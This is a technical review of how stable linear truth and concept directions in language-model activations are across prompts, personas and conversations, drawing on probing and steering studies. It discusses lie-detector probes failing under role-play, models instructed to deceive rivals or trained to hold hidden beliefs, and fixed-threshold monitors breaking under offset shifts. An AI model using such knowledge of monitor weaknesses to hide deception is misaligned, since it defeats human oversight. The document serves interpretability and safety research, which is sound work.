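# Stability of linear feature directions across prompts and personas

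## What a concept direction is and how its stability is measured

Before a large language model produces its next word, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers called activations. A concept direction is a fixed vector in the space of those activations that separates examples with some concept, such as truth or deception, from examples without it. Researchers measure how far an activation lies along this direction to detect the concept (linear probing), or add the direction to the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour (steering). Both uses assume that a direction found in one setting represents the same concept in another. But researchers have usually found the direction in only one setting, while the same model may answer plain questions, follow odd instructions or play a character.

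von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, put the assumption to a hard test on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. One of their probes had learned from plain true and false statements about where cities are and what Spanish words mean. They then put the model into character with a system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. One such prompt made the model a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer, and the question was whether the Earth travels around the Sun once each year. In character, the model denies it. The researchers placed this denial and the correct answer under the same astronomer prompt, scored both with the probe, and did the same for 15 characters with roughly 100 questions each. The chance that a random correct answer outscored a random false one, a measure known as AUROC, was 0.607. Guessing gives 0.5.

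That number has several possible explanations. The model may represent truth along a different direction when it plays the astronomer, or along the same direction but with true and false answers closer together. The probe's output may also match the astronomer's opinion on some questions and the facts on others. The character may not be the main cause, since the AUROC under the same characters was 0.885 when the researchers formatted the same training statements as chat turns and read the activation at the end-of-turn marker.

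### From activations to a direction

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a running sum, called the residual stream, as input and adds its output to it. An activation is the value of that sum for one token at one layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each.

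The choice of token matters because the activation at a token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the example "The earth is round", where the activation at "The" cannot contain anything about "round". Most truth probes therefore use the last word or the full stop, where the activation can draw on the whole sentence.

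The choice of layer matters at least as much. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities, and from layer 4 onwards the probes were nearly perfect on other sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked false sentences above true ones almost every time. The problem went away in the middle layers. A direction is therefore always specific to a layer and token position, and the phrase "the truth direction of this model" can hide differences between them.

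Given an activation $h$, a linear probe computes the score

$$s(h) = w^\top h + b,$$

where $w$ is the direction and $b$ a constant that fixes where zero lies. A positive score counts as "true". One common way to find $w$ is logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log \sigma(s(h_i)) + (1-y_i)\log(1-\sigma(s(h_i))) \,\big]$$

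over labelled examples, with $y_i = 1$ for true statements and $0$ for false ones. The other common way needs no optimisation. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones:

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

These two methods can give quite different vectors from the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression tilts its direction away from any other feature that overlaps with truth and varies in the training set, because the tilt separates the classes more cleanly. In the idealised case of two Gaussian clusters with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, logistic regression finds $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, up to scale. If a new prompt changes how much the activations vary in other respects, $\Sigma$ changes, and a freshly trained logistic probe will turn even though the means for true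 and false statements, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, stay the same.

Steering uses the same vector to change the activation, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha w$ for some strength $\alpha$ before the model continues its computation. Marks and Tegmark chose the strength so that, on the probe's scale, adding the vector moved an average false statement to the position of an average true one. They then had models label statements about Spanish words TRUE or FALSE. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true statements. They found that a direction can classify statements well but have little effect when used for steering. With directions from the city statements, LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.77 with difference in means but only 0.13 with logistic regression, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements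 about equally well.

### Measures of stability

Two studies can disagree about whether a direction is stable simply because they measured different things.

Some studies extract the direction again in the new context and compare it with the old one by cosine similarity, $w^\top w' / (\lVert w\rVert \lVert w'\rVert)$, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a cosine well below 1 can still indicate that two directions are related. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found a cosine of about 0.58 between truth probes trained on Llama 3.3 70B and on a version with emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful data. The two probes are about 55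 degrees apart, but much closer than random directions would be. Probes fitted to different samples from the same context will not match exactly either, so a cosine measured across contexts should be compared with that baseline.

Other studies keep the old vector and use AUROC to measure how well it ranks the new examples. This is related to comparing directions, since *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites evidence that the geometry between probe directions predicts how well the probes transfer. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the constant $b$, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change their order. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy fell from 82% on TruthfulQA to an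 average of 54% on eight other datasets. They labelled each example by the sign of its score, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the probe ranked the new examples poorly or ranked them fairly well but with zero as the wrong threshold.

AUROC is unaffected by a shift in the scores only if the positive and negative examples come from the same context. One probe that von Klinski and colleagues evaluated had learned to separate instructions to be honest from instructions to be dishonest. Its AUROC was 0.862 when the correct answers came from the default prompt and the false ones from a character's prompt, but 0.438, slightly worse than guessing, when both came from the character's prompt. In the first comparison, the label could be predicted from the prompt alone, so a probe that only detected the presence of a character would have scored well.

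For the size and sign of the separation, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, complete each yes/no question $q_i$ with both answers and add up the differences in score between the right one, $a_i^+$, and the wrong one, $a_i^-$:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\, s(q_i, a_i^+) - s(q_i, a_i^-) \,\big].$$

The constant cancels here too. A shrinking margin means the classes are moving closer together, and a negative margin means they have inverted, with wrong answers scoring higher on balance. In a warm-up experiment, Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, was told that it was "opposite day" and given a couple of example exchanges with reversed answers. The margin on basic science questions went from clearly positive to negative. Because the margin is a sum, a few questions with very wide gaps can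 outweigh many small reversals, so it is worth reading alongside AUROC.

The constant that drops out of these measures is still a real quantity. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe on raw text and applied it to statements wrapped in a chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. At layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B it still ranked true above false with an AUROC of 0.92, and at layer 24 of the smaller Qwen 3 8B with 0.99, against about 0.98 when training and test formats matched. What differed was the offset, a shift of all scores together, and for that reason they report gaps between groups of statements and not raw scores. A monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would have no such remedy. (In layers 24 to 30 of the Llama model even the ranking fell to chance.)

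Whether steering keeps its effect is a separate question, because it depends on how later layers process the vector. Lampinen and colleagues report that steering along the same direction can have dramatically different effects at different points in a conversation.

These measures can disagree even in two dimensions. In this example, each activation is a pair of numbers and the old probe has $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, so the score is the first number. Each class has three examples, with scores two below the class average, at the average and two above it. The new direction in each context is the difference between the two class means.

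| Context | Mean of true | Mean of false | Cosine, old and new direction | AUROC of old probe | Gap in mean score | Midpoint of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Shifted | (15, 0) | (9, 0) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Turned | (3, 4) | (−3, −4) | 0.6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Squeezed | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversed | (−3, 0) | (3, 0) | −1 | 0 | −6 | 0 |

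In the shifted context, the direction is unchanged and the probe scores every true statement above every false one, but it still labels every false statement true. Comparing true statements from the plain context with false ones from the shifted context gives an AUROC of 0, although the probe ranks statements perfectly within each context. In the squeezed context, the direction is also unchanged, but the probe ranks a third of the true-false pairs in the wrong order.

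In the turned context, the old probe works as well as before, although a new one would point 53 degrees away. Steering along the old direction by adding $(6, 0)$ moves the average false statement to $(3, -4)$. The old probe scores that point as true, but real true statements average $(3, 4)$, eight units away. The model will now treat the statement as true if its later layers use only the first coordinate, but steering will have no effect if they use only the second.

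### False, or false according to the character

Every measure that uses labelled examples relies on the labels being clear, but role-play makes them ambiguous. A persona is the character a model is playing, whether a prompt, the conversation or further training has set it. The Assistant persona is the helpful default of a chat model. When a model playing a Ptolemaic astronomer denies that the Earth goes around the Sun, the denial is false but matches what the astronomer believes. The label "false" could therefore mean that a statement is false, which is the same for every persona, or that the character believes it is false, which depends on the persona.

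von Klinski and colleagues label by the content. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the Assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and they keep only questions on which the Assistant is right. Their reason is practical: a user exposed to a falsehood is no better off because the model was in character. Someone who cares about intent might prefer the other labelling, on which a sincere astronomer does not lie. In their data the character and the facts disagree on every question, so switching from one labelling to the other turns an AUROC of $x$ into $1 - x$. An AUROC near 0 would therefore be a disaster for a detector of falsehoods and an excellent result for a detector of the character's disbelief. The opening figure of 0.607 becomes 0.393, which is poor on either reading, though an average over 15 characters could conceal some that lean one way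 and some that lean the other.

Preferences give a clearer example. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, estimated from its choices how much it favoured each task, and trained a linear probe to predict those values. Harmful tasks scored on average 4.52 lower than matched benign ones under the Assistant persona, but 1.15 higher under a prompt for an evil persona. The direction therefore has the wrong sign under the evil persona if it is interpreted as detecting harmless content, but the right sign under both personas if it is interpreted as indicating what the current persona prefers. The preference interpretation fits better, though only loosely, since the probe's scores had a correlation of just 0.24 with the evil persona's own preferences.

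Ordinary training data cannot show whether a probe has learned what is true or what the speaker believes, because the two nearly always match when the Assistant is speaking. Telling them apart requires data designed to make them differ. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They trained probes on Alice's contexts, applied them in Bob's, and measured AUROC only on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, so that 1 means the probe follows the truth and 0 means it follows Bob. In the middle layers, the probes mostly followed the truth. This result is encouraging, but a keyword that triggers trained errors is much simpler than a character with a worldview.

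Sturgeon and colleagues separate the two readings differently, by comparing claims that are all false. For a model playing Darwin, they compare false claims that people in Darwin's time believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with false claims on similar topics that Darwin would have rejected. If a direction tracks only content, the gap between the two groups along that direction should be the same with and without the Darwin prompt. Any increase in the gap under the prompt is the persona-relative part.

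### Early history of truth probes

The idea of a truth direction became established with Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Without using labels, they paired each question with both "Yes" and "No" and looked for a direction along which the two answers received confident probabilities that added up to one. They also tested stability by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but their method's accuracy did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

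Levinstein and Herrmann raised doubts within months. They rebuilt an earlier kind of truth probe, a small nonlinear neural network, and found that its accuracy on scientific facts fell from 83% to 41% when they negated the sentences. They also listed properties that coincide with truth on any dataset people can label with confidence, including "commonly believed" and "believed by person X". The second matters for personas because a probe could track what one person believes instead of what is true. Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark answered part of the criticism by training on statements together with their opposites. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary. Marks and Tegmark did not try to separate true statements from widely believed ones.

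At the end of 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy Burns and colleagues' consistency condition as well as truth does. When they added a line about whether a character called Alice thought a film review was positive, the unsupervised probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Liu and colleagues had more encouraging results, raising accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70% by training on over 40 datasets. Results were still mixed in 2026, when Cooney's *Did you lie?* tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models. The detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had induced the lie, but every detector based on activations did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

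## Theoretical reasons for a direction to hold or to shift

None of these experiments explains why a direction should stay the same when the context changes. Several theories are relevant, but they differ on what a direction represents, and therefore on what should happen to it when a prompt asks the model to adopt a persona, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer.

### Concepts as fixed directions

The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers use the phrase for at least three claims. It can mean that the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the one from "man" to "woman", that a linear probe can measure a concept, or that adding a vector changes only that concept. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis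 Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats it as a family of hypotheses, differing in which representations count as the same.

Park and colleagues proved how these claims are connected at the model's last step. There the model has turned the context $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$, and every word $y$ has its own vector $\gamma(y)$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y))$, so the choice between two words depends only on the difference between their vectors:

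$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

If this difference is parallel to the same direction $\bar\gamma$ for every male-female pair, the right-hand side becomes $\alpha\,\lambda(x)^\top\bar\gamma$, where $\alpha > 0$ depends on the word pair. The word vectors do not change with the prompt, so the same $\bar\gamma$ applies in every conversation and for every persona.

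This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect stability, but it applies to little of what truth probes do. The proof concerns the model's last step, while truth probes usually read middle layers. The proof also covers only concepts that correspond to a fixed contrast between words. Truth doesn't, because whether "Yes" is the true answer depends on the question. The direction between "Yes" and "No" can therefore stay fixed while the astronomer's answers become wrong.

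A probe can also fail when the concept's direction has not moved. In an example from Park and colleagues, the French text in the training data is mostly about men, so a probe for French may partly detect gender. Similarly, a truth probe trained only on the Assistant's answers could detect anything that correlates with truth in those answers.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that next-word prediction and gradient descent together favour linear representations in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular. If truth and persona were independent in this sense, a persona prompt would move activations almost perpendicular to the truth direction and leave a truth probe's scores mostly unchanged. This reasoning doesn't apply to a character defined by false beliefs about astronomy, because that persona is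 not independent of the truth about astronomy.

### Truth as a property of the surrounding text

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that representing truth helps a language model predict the next word, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax, for example, is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that tracks whether the text so far is reliable will therefore make better predictions.

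Their evidence from real text is weak. In 2,913 news articles, annotators marked 2.1% of events as certainly false, and pairs of events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels mark events that did not happen, and an article can truthfully report that something did not happen.

The more useful part is a small model in which they could follow the whole process, a one-layer transformer trained on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. In each sequence the attributes were either both correct or both random. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a direction separating true from false appeared only after about 7,500.

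The direction arises because the model retrieves the attribute it has memorised for the subject and subtracts the attribute in its input. If the two match, much of the activation cancels and the vector gets shorter. Normalisation then rescales all vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect. This rescaling also makes the model more confident about the next fact after a true statement.

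In this small model a persona could not reverse the direction, because the comparison always uses the same memorised facts. A false context should instead move later activations towards the "false" side, which would appear as an offset in a probe's output. The same researchers found a compatible result in Llama 3 8B, using statements about which language a person speaks. When two false sentences came first instead of two true ones, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of 4.55. Adding the difference in means between true and false statements at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again, even after false sentences, so the direction kept its effect.

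The small model differs from role-play because its false statements are random, while an astronomer's errors are systematic. A model trained on pages by many such astronomers would predict the pages better if it stored what each astronomer says and compared new statements with it. The resulting direction would track agreement with the speaker's other statements. Ravfogel and colleagues' setup cannot show whether this happens, because it has only one correct attribute per subject. In that setup, "true" also means "most frequent in the training data", which is close to the "commonly believed" confound that Levinstein and Herrmann raised. Ravfogel and colleagues left open whether the direction carries over from one kind of fact to another.

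### Context as evidence and steering as a prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a persona as a hypothesis $c$ to which the model assigns a probability. They call this probability a belief. Earlier exchanges in the prompt are evidence for $c$, while steering changes its prior probability, the one it has before any evidence. On the scale of log-odds, the two simply add:

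$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{1-P(c\mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of earlier exchanges in character, $m$ is the steering strength, and $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. Because of the exponent, each further exchange has less effect than the one before.

One test of the formula used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. After up to 128 earlier exchanges, the model had to say whether it would make a given statement. The formula's predictions at steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

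According to the formula, a steering vector adds the same amount $a\,m$ to the log-odds in every context, but its effect on behaviour can vary enormously because it depends on the starting log-odds. Suppose, with invented values, that the log-odds after $N$ exchanges are $a\,m - 6 + \sqrt{N}$ and the vector contributes $a\,m = 2$. With no earlier exchanges, the vector raises the probability of answering in character from 0.2% to 1.8%. After 25 exchanges it raises it from 27% to 73%, and after 100 from 98.2% to 99.8%. Someone who looked only at behaviour might wrongly conclude that the direction's meaning had changed.

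The formula can't describe a vector whose effect changes sign, and Lampinen and colleagues found cases in which the same intervention pushed behaviour in opposite directions at different points in a conversation. The formula therefore can't hold for every concept and context. The evidence for it also covers only concepts treated as either present or absent, models of up to about 9 billion parameters, and a moderate range of steering strengths, although it did fit a task without personas, in which the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in phi-4-mini-instruct it had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues also found, but could not explain, that vectors extracted from prompts with several exchanges steered more weakly than vectors from a single question, even after they scaled all of them to equal length. This is hard to reconcile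 with the idea of a single direction.

### Characters and their author

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character, with no authentic voice of its own underneath. More precisely, the chatbot plays a set of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. The paper compares this process to a game of twenty questions in which the answerer never picks an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones.

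In their example of a factual error, a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final may state that France are the champions. The statement is false, but a knowledgeable person would have said it in 2018. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the model represents its characters internally, so their view alone does not imply anything about activations. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that representations reorganise to fit the current role. If so, a "factuality" direction would track what the character would assert, and it would invert on exactly the questions the character gets wrong.

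In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) start from a similar view but are more optimistic about probes. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and that the model reuses the same representations for all the characters. Part of their evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features respond to sycophantic or sarcastic people in ordinary text, and adding them to the activations makes the Assistant sycophantic or sarcastic too. They therefore expect deception by the Assistant to look much like deception by people in the training text, and they recommend building probes for it. They also warn that later training creates some new representations, and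 that current methods may be better at finding the reused ones.

These two predictions are compatible because they concern different concepts. "This character is being deceptive" can have the same direction for every character, while whether "this character would assert this" is true depends on the character.

Marks and colleagues also discuss a story in which someone claims that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have made the mistake, or may know better and have given the character a false belief. If a language model is like the author who knows better, it should represent both the fact and the character's belief. A probe trained on the Assistant's answers could then pick up either one or a mixture. This argument rests on an analogy, but it would explain why some probes follow the facts under a persona while others follow the persona's beliefs.

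### Features over a long text

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) criticise interpretability tools for ignoring how activations develop over a text. They show that the training objective of a sparse autoencoder amounts to assuming that features at different positions are independent and that the number of features needed to describe an activation stays about the same throughout the text. Neither assumption held in the models they measured. Activations took more dimensions to describe later in a text, and the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation.

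Lampinen and colleagues cite this work when they warn that features may not keep their meaning over a conversation. The formal result is narrower, because a feature can be strongly correlated from one token to the next and still keep the same meaning throughout, and the proof does not cover linear probes. However, the statistics of activations depend on position in the text, and this does matter for probes. A shift in the average activation can add an offset to a probe's scores, and a change in the covariance can rotate the best separating direction.

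### From geometry to transfer

The theories describe whether a direction stays fixed, turns or reverses, while most experiments report AUROC. We can calculate how the two are related if we make the idealising assumption that, in the new context, the activations of true and false statements form two Gaussian clusters with the same covariance $\Sigma$. Let $\Delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$ be the difference between the cluster means.

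For a probe with direction $w$, a random true statement outscores a random false one by $w^\top\Delta$ on average, with variance $2\,w^\top\Sigma w$. The chance that this difference is positive is the AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_w}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad d_w = \frac{w^\top\Delta}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The separation $d_w$ is the gap between the average scores, measured in standard deviations within a class.

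The best direction in the new context is $v = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. Replacing $\Delta$ with $\Sigma v$ gives

$$d_w = d_v\cdot\cos_\Sigma(w,v), \qquad \cos_\Sigma(w,v) = \frac{w^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}.$$

So the old probe's separation equals the best achievable separation times a cosine in which the covariance weights each dimension. With a best separation of 3, the results are:

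| Weighted cosine | Separation of old probe | AUROC of old probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.983 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.856 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.198 |

At a cosine of 0.5, the probe still ranks 86% of pairs correctly. Inferring the cosine from the AUROC is less reliable. The AUROC of 0.607 that von Klinski and colleagues measured under role-play would fit a weighted cosine of 0.13 if the best separation were 3, or 0.77 if it were only 0.5. In the first case the direction has turned, and in the second the two classes have mostly moved closer together. Training a new probe in the new context would distinguish these cases.

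The ordinary cosine can be badly misleading because activations vary a lot in a few dimensions and hardly at all in the rest. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimate that their data from Llama 3.3 70B had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Suppose that 100 dimensions have variance 1 and the other 8,092 have variance 0.0001, and that two probes share a component of length 1 in the first group but have unrelated components of length 3 in the second. Their ordinary cosine is about 0.1, but their weighted cosine is 0.999, and they rank statements almost identically. If their components are instead opposite in the first group and identical in the second, their ordinary cosine is 0.8, but their weighted cosine is −0.998, and one probe reverses the other's ranking.

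Park and colleagues give a deeper reason not to rely on the ordinary cosine. If we stretch and skew the context vectors at the model's last step and make a compensating change to the word vectors, every prediction stays the same. Training therefore doesn't determine the angles between directions. The weighted cosine stays the same under these changes because the covariance changes along with the vectors.

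Ying and colleagues found that their version, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity, predicts transfer between datasets almost perfectly. They use the covariance of the whole test set, with true and false statements together, so their measure also includes the gap between the classes. For equally large classes, the full covariance is $\Sigma + \tfrac14\Delta\Delta^\top$. With a best separation of 3, this changes weighted cosines of 0.5 and −0.4 to 0.72 and −0.62. The AUROCs in the table are almost linear in these new values. Ying and colleagues observed a nearly linear relationship in their data and left its explanation open. The idealised case offers a possible explanation, though real activations may not be Gaussian, and true and false statements may not have the same covariance.

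### Observations that would separate the accounts

One useful test is how far a change spreads across topics. If the model keeps a single estimate of how reliable the text is, false statements about one topic should also affect questions about unrelated facts, whereas if it follows a character, only the questions that character gets wrong should change. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed conversations to Gemma 3 27B, the margin roughly held for generic questions but inverted for questions about the conversation's topic, which favours the character account.

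A more controlled version would compare two prompts that put the same number of false statements before a question. In the first, the statements would be chosen at random, and in the second, they would all come from one worldview. If the model uses a single reliability estimate, both prompts should have similar effects. The character account predicts an inversion only with the second prompt, and only for claims that belong to the worldview.

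An argument between two characters tests whether evidence builds up into one belief. If it does, the opposing statements should partly cancel. If the direction instead follows the current role, scores along it should swing back and forth as the speaker changes, which is what Lampinen and colleagues found. Bigelow and colleagues' approach could accommodate this by treating the speaker's identity as part of the evidence, but their formula would then need more than one belief.

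To test the additive formula for steering, researchers would need to measure the effect of the same vector in log-odds after contexts of different lengths. A constant shift in log-odds would support the formula even if the effect on behaviour varied widely. A shift that changed size would be evidence against the formula, and one that changed sign would rule it out for that concept.

The hardest question is whether the model represents the facts separately from the character's beliefs. Researchers could train two new probes on the model's activations under a persona, one to predict what is true and one to predict what the character believes, using statements where the two often differ. If both probes worked on new topics and on characters left out of training, that would suggest the model represents the facts and the character's beliefs separately. If only the belief probe worked, a monitor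 could not use any linear probe to recover the facts from those activations.

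## Changing the instruction or the premises while the statement stays the same

The most direct way to test whether a direction is stable across contexts is to keep one statement fixed and change only the text around it. For example, a researcher can present "The city of Paris is in France" on its own, after a question about correctness, after other claims, or after an order to lie. Because the statement is the same each time, a change in the probe's results can't come from a new topic or vocabulary, whereas it could when a probe is tested on a different dataset.

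Training a new probe in each context and reusing a frozen one can give opposite answers about whether a direction is stable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) compared both methods on the same activations. Llama-3.1-8B received a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an instruction to deceive rivals who asked for it, but not allies. The probes were trained to predict the bit from conversations with allies, then tested on conversations with rivals. With a new probe for each of 14 wordings of the instruction, AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the truth direction. A single frozen probe, trained on a fifteenth wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For the wording with the largest gap, both probes were perfect on held-out conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. At least two directions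 therefore fit the ally data, but only the frozen probe's direction still ranked the bit correctly with rivals.

Frozen probes can do worse than newly trained ones. In another of Jayabahu's tests, on Gemma-2-9B, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. Probes trained on the version that stated the bit, then frozen, scored as low as 0.282, while newly trained probes reached 1.000 by layer 24.

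### Asking whether a statement is correct

Poulis and colleagues compared a bare statement with the same statement placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They trained probes on nine tasks, at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Three tasks needed only recall: single facts about cities, negated facts, and pairs of facts joined by "and". Three needed counting, such as checking how many cities in a list are in Germany, although the easiest, with two cities, can be solved by a shortcut without counting. The other three were equations with one, two or three operations. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

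On the recall tasks, the direction learned from bare statements was almost perpendicular to the one learned with the question. On counting and arithmetic, the two were more alike, at least in the last layers. Noise in the fitting probably doesn't explain the difference, because probes trained with differently worded instructions had a high cosine similarity with one another. The model may represent truth differently when it reads a statement than when it has to judge it.

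The control experiments complicate this conclusion. Each probe reads the last token, which is a full stop in the bare statement and a colon after "Answer". Replacing that colon with a full stop changed almost nothing. But when Poulis and colleagues kept the question and deleted the word "Answer", the direction returned most of the way to that of the bare statement. When they kept "Answer:" and replaced the question with "Read the following sentence" or a nonsense phrase, the cosine with the bare statement's direction was still low in most layers, though not as low as with the question. Much of the change in direction therefore seems to depend on whether the probe reads the end of a sentence or the point at which the model is about to answer. The instructions whose directions agreed all ended in "Answer:", which probably explains part of their agreement.

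Probes trained on bare statements often still worked when the question was added, despite the low cosine similarity. For single facts and their negations, AUROC dropped sharply only in certain layers. For the counting probes, it dropped a lot across all layers. The drops were smaller for the arithmetic probes, and the largest was at layer 12 on one-operation equations, where AUROC was only about 0.65 even on bare equations.

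The instruction also improved transfer between tasks. With bare statements at layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the recall tasks, but a probe trained on two-operation equations transferred poorly. With instructions, the averages rose to 1.0 for the first probe and 0.96 for the second. The neutral and nonsense prefixes brought no such gain, so the request for a judgement matters. Perhaps a model asked for a verdict converts both arithmetic and recall into a common "correct or incorrect" signal before it answers. If so, the shared direction could represent the upcoming answer rather than the truth. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the models' answers. In the Gemma models, the gain appeared mainly in transfer from counting to recall.

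No instruction fixed the poor results on the harder tasks. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. Most of the difficulty was already present with three cities. For three-operation equations after "Is the following correct?", even a probe trained on such equations reached only 0.59. These true and false examples were hard to separate with any linear probe. A change in the feature's direction can't explain the result, because a probe trained on the equations would have found the new direction.

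### Why negation reverses early probes

Adding "not" is a small change in wording that reverses the correct label. To explain why their probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements backwards, Poulis and colleagues used a model of activations from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024):

$$h = \mu + \tau\,(t_G + p\,t_P).$$

Here $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a direction whose relation to truth reverses when the statement is negated.

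The formula implies a simple condition for inversion. On plain statements, a difference in means points along $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, the true and false examples differ along $t_G - t_P$. The gap in average score when the first direction meets the second is therefore proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)^\top(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2,$$

so the probe inverts whenever $t_P$ is the longer vector. The measurements roughly fit this, although Poulis and colleagues used logistic probes. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and by layer 16 $t_G$ was ahead and $t_P$ was fading. Bürger and colleagues had found their two directions at layer 12, which on this evidence is a stage the model passes through and not how it represents truth at every depth.

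$t_P$ plausibly represents whether two names belong together. Paris and France do, so a plain statement linking them is true and a negated one is false. An early layer may have retrieved this association without combining it with the word "not". A probe trained only on plain statements can't distinguish the association from truth, because both give the same label on every training example.

### Premises that should and should not matter

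The question "Is the following correct?" contains no information about Paris, so adding it should not change whether a statement about Paris counts as true, but adding a premise can. Suppose a text states that December is not in winter in New York, and then that New York's days are shortest in December. A reader who accepts the premise should doubt the second claim, while a reader who knows the premise is false should ignore it. Both responses are reasonable, so a shift in a probe's score is not necessarily an error. A reversal can also be the right response to Lampinen and colleagues' "opposite day" prompt. But a premise with no bearing on the claim should not change either reader's judgment.

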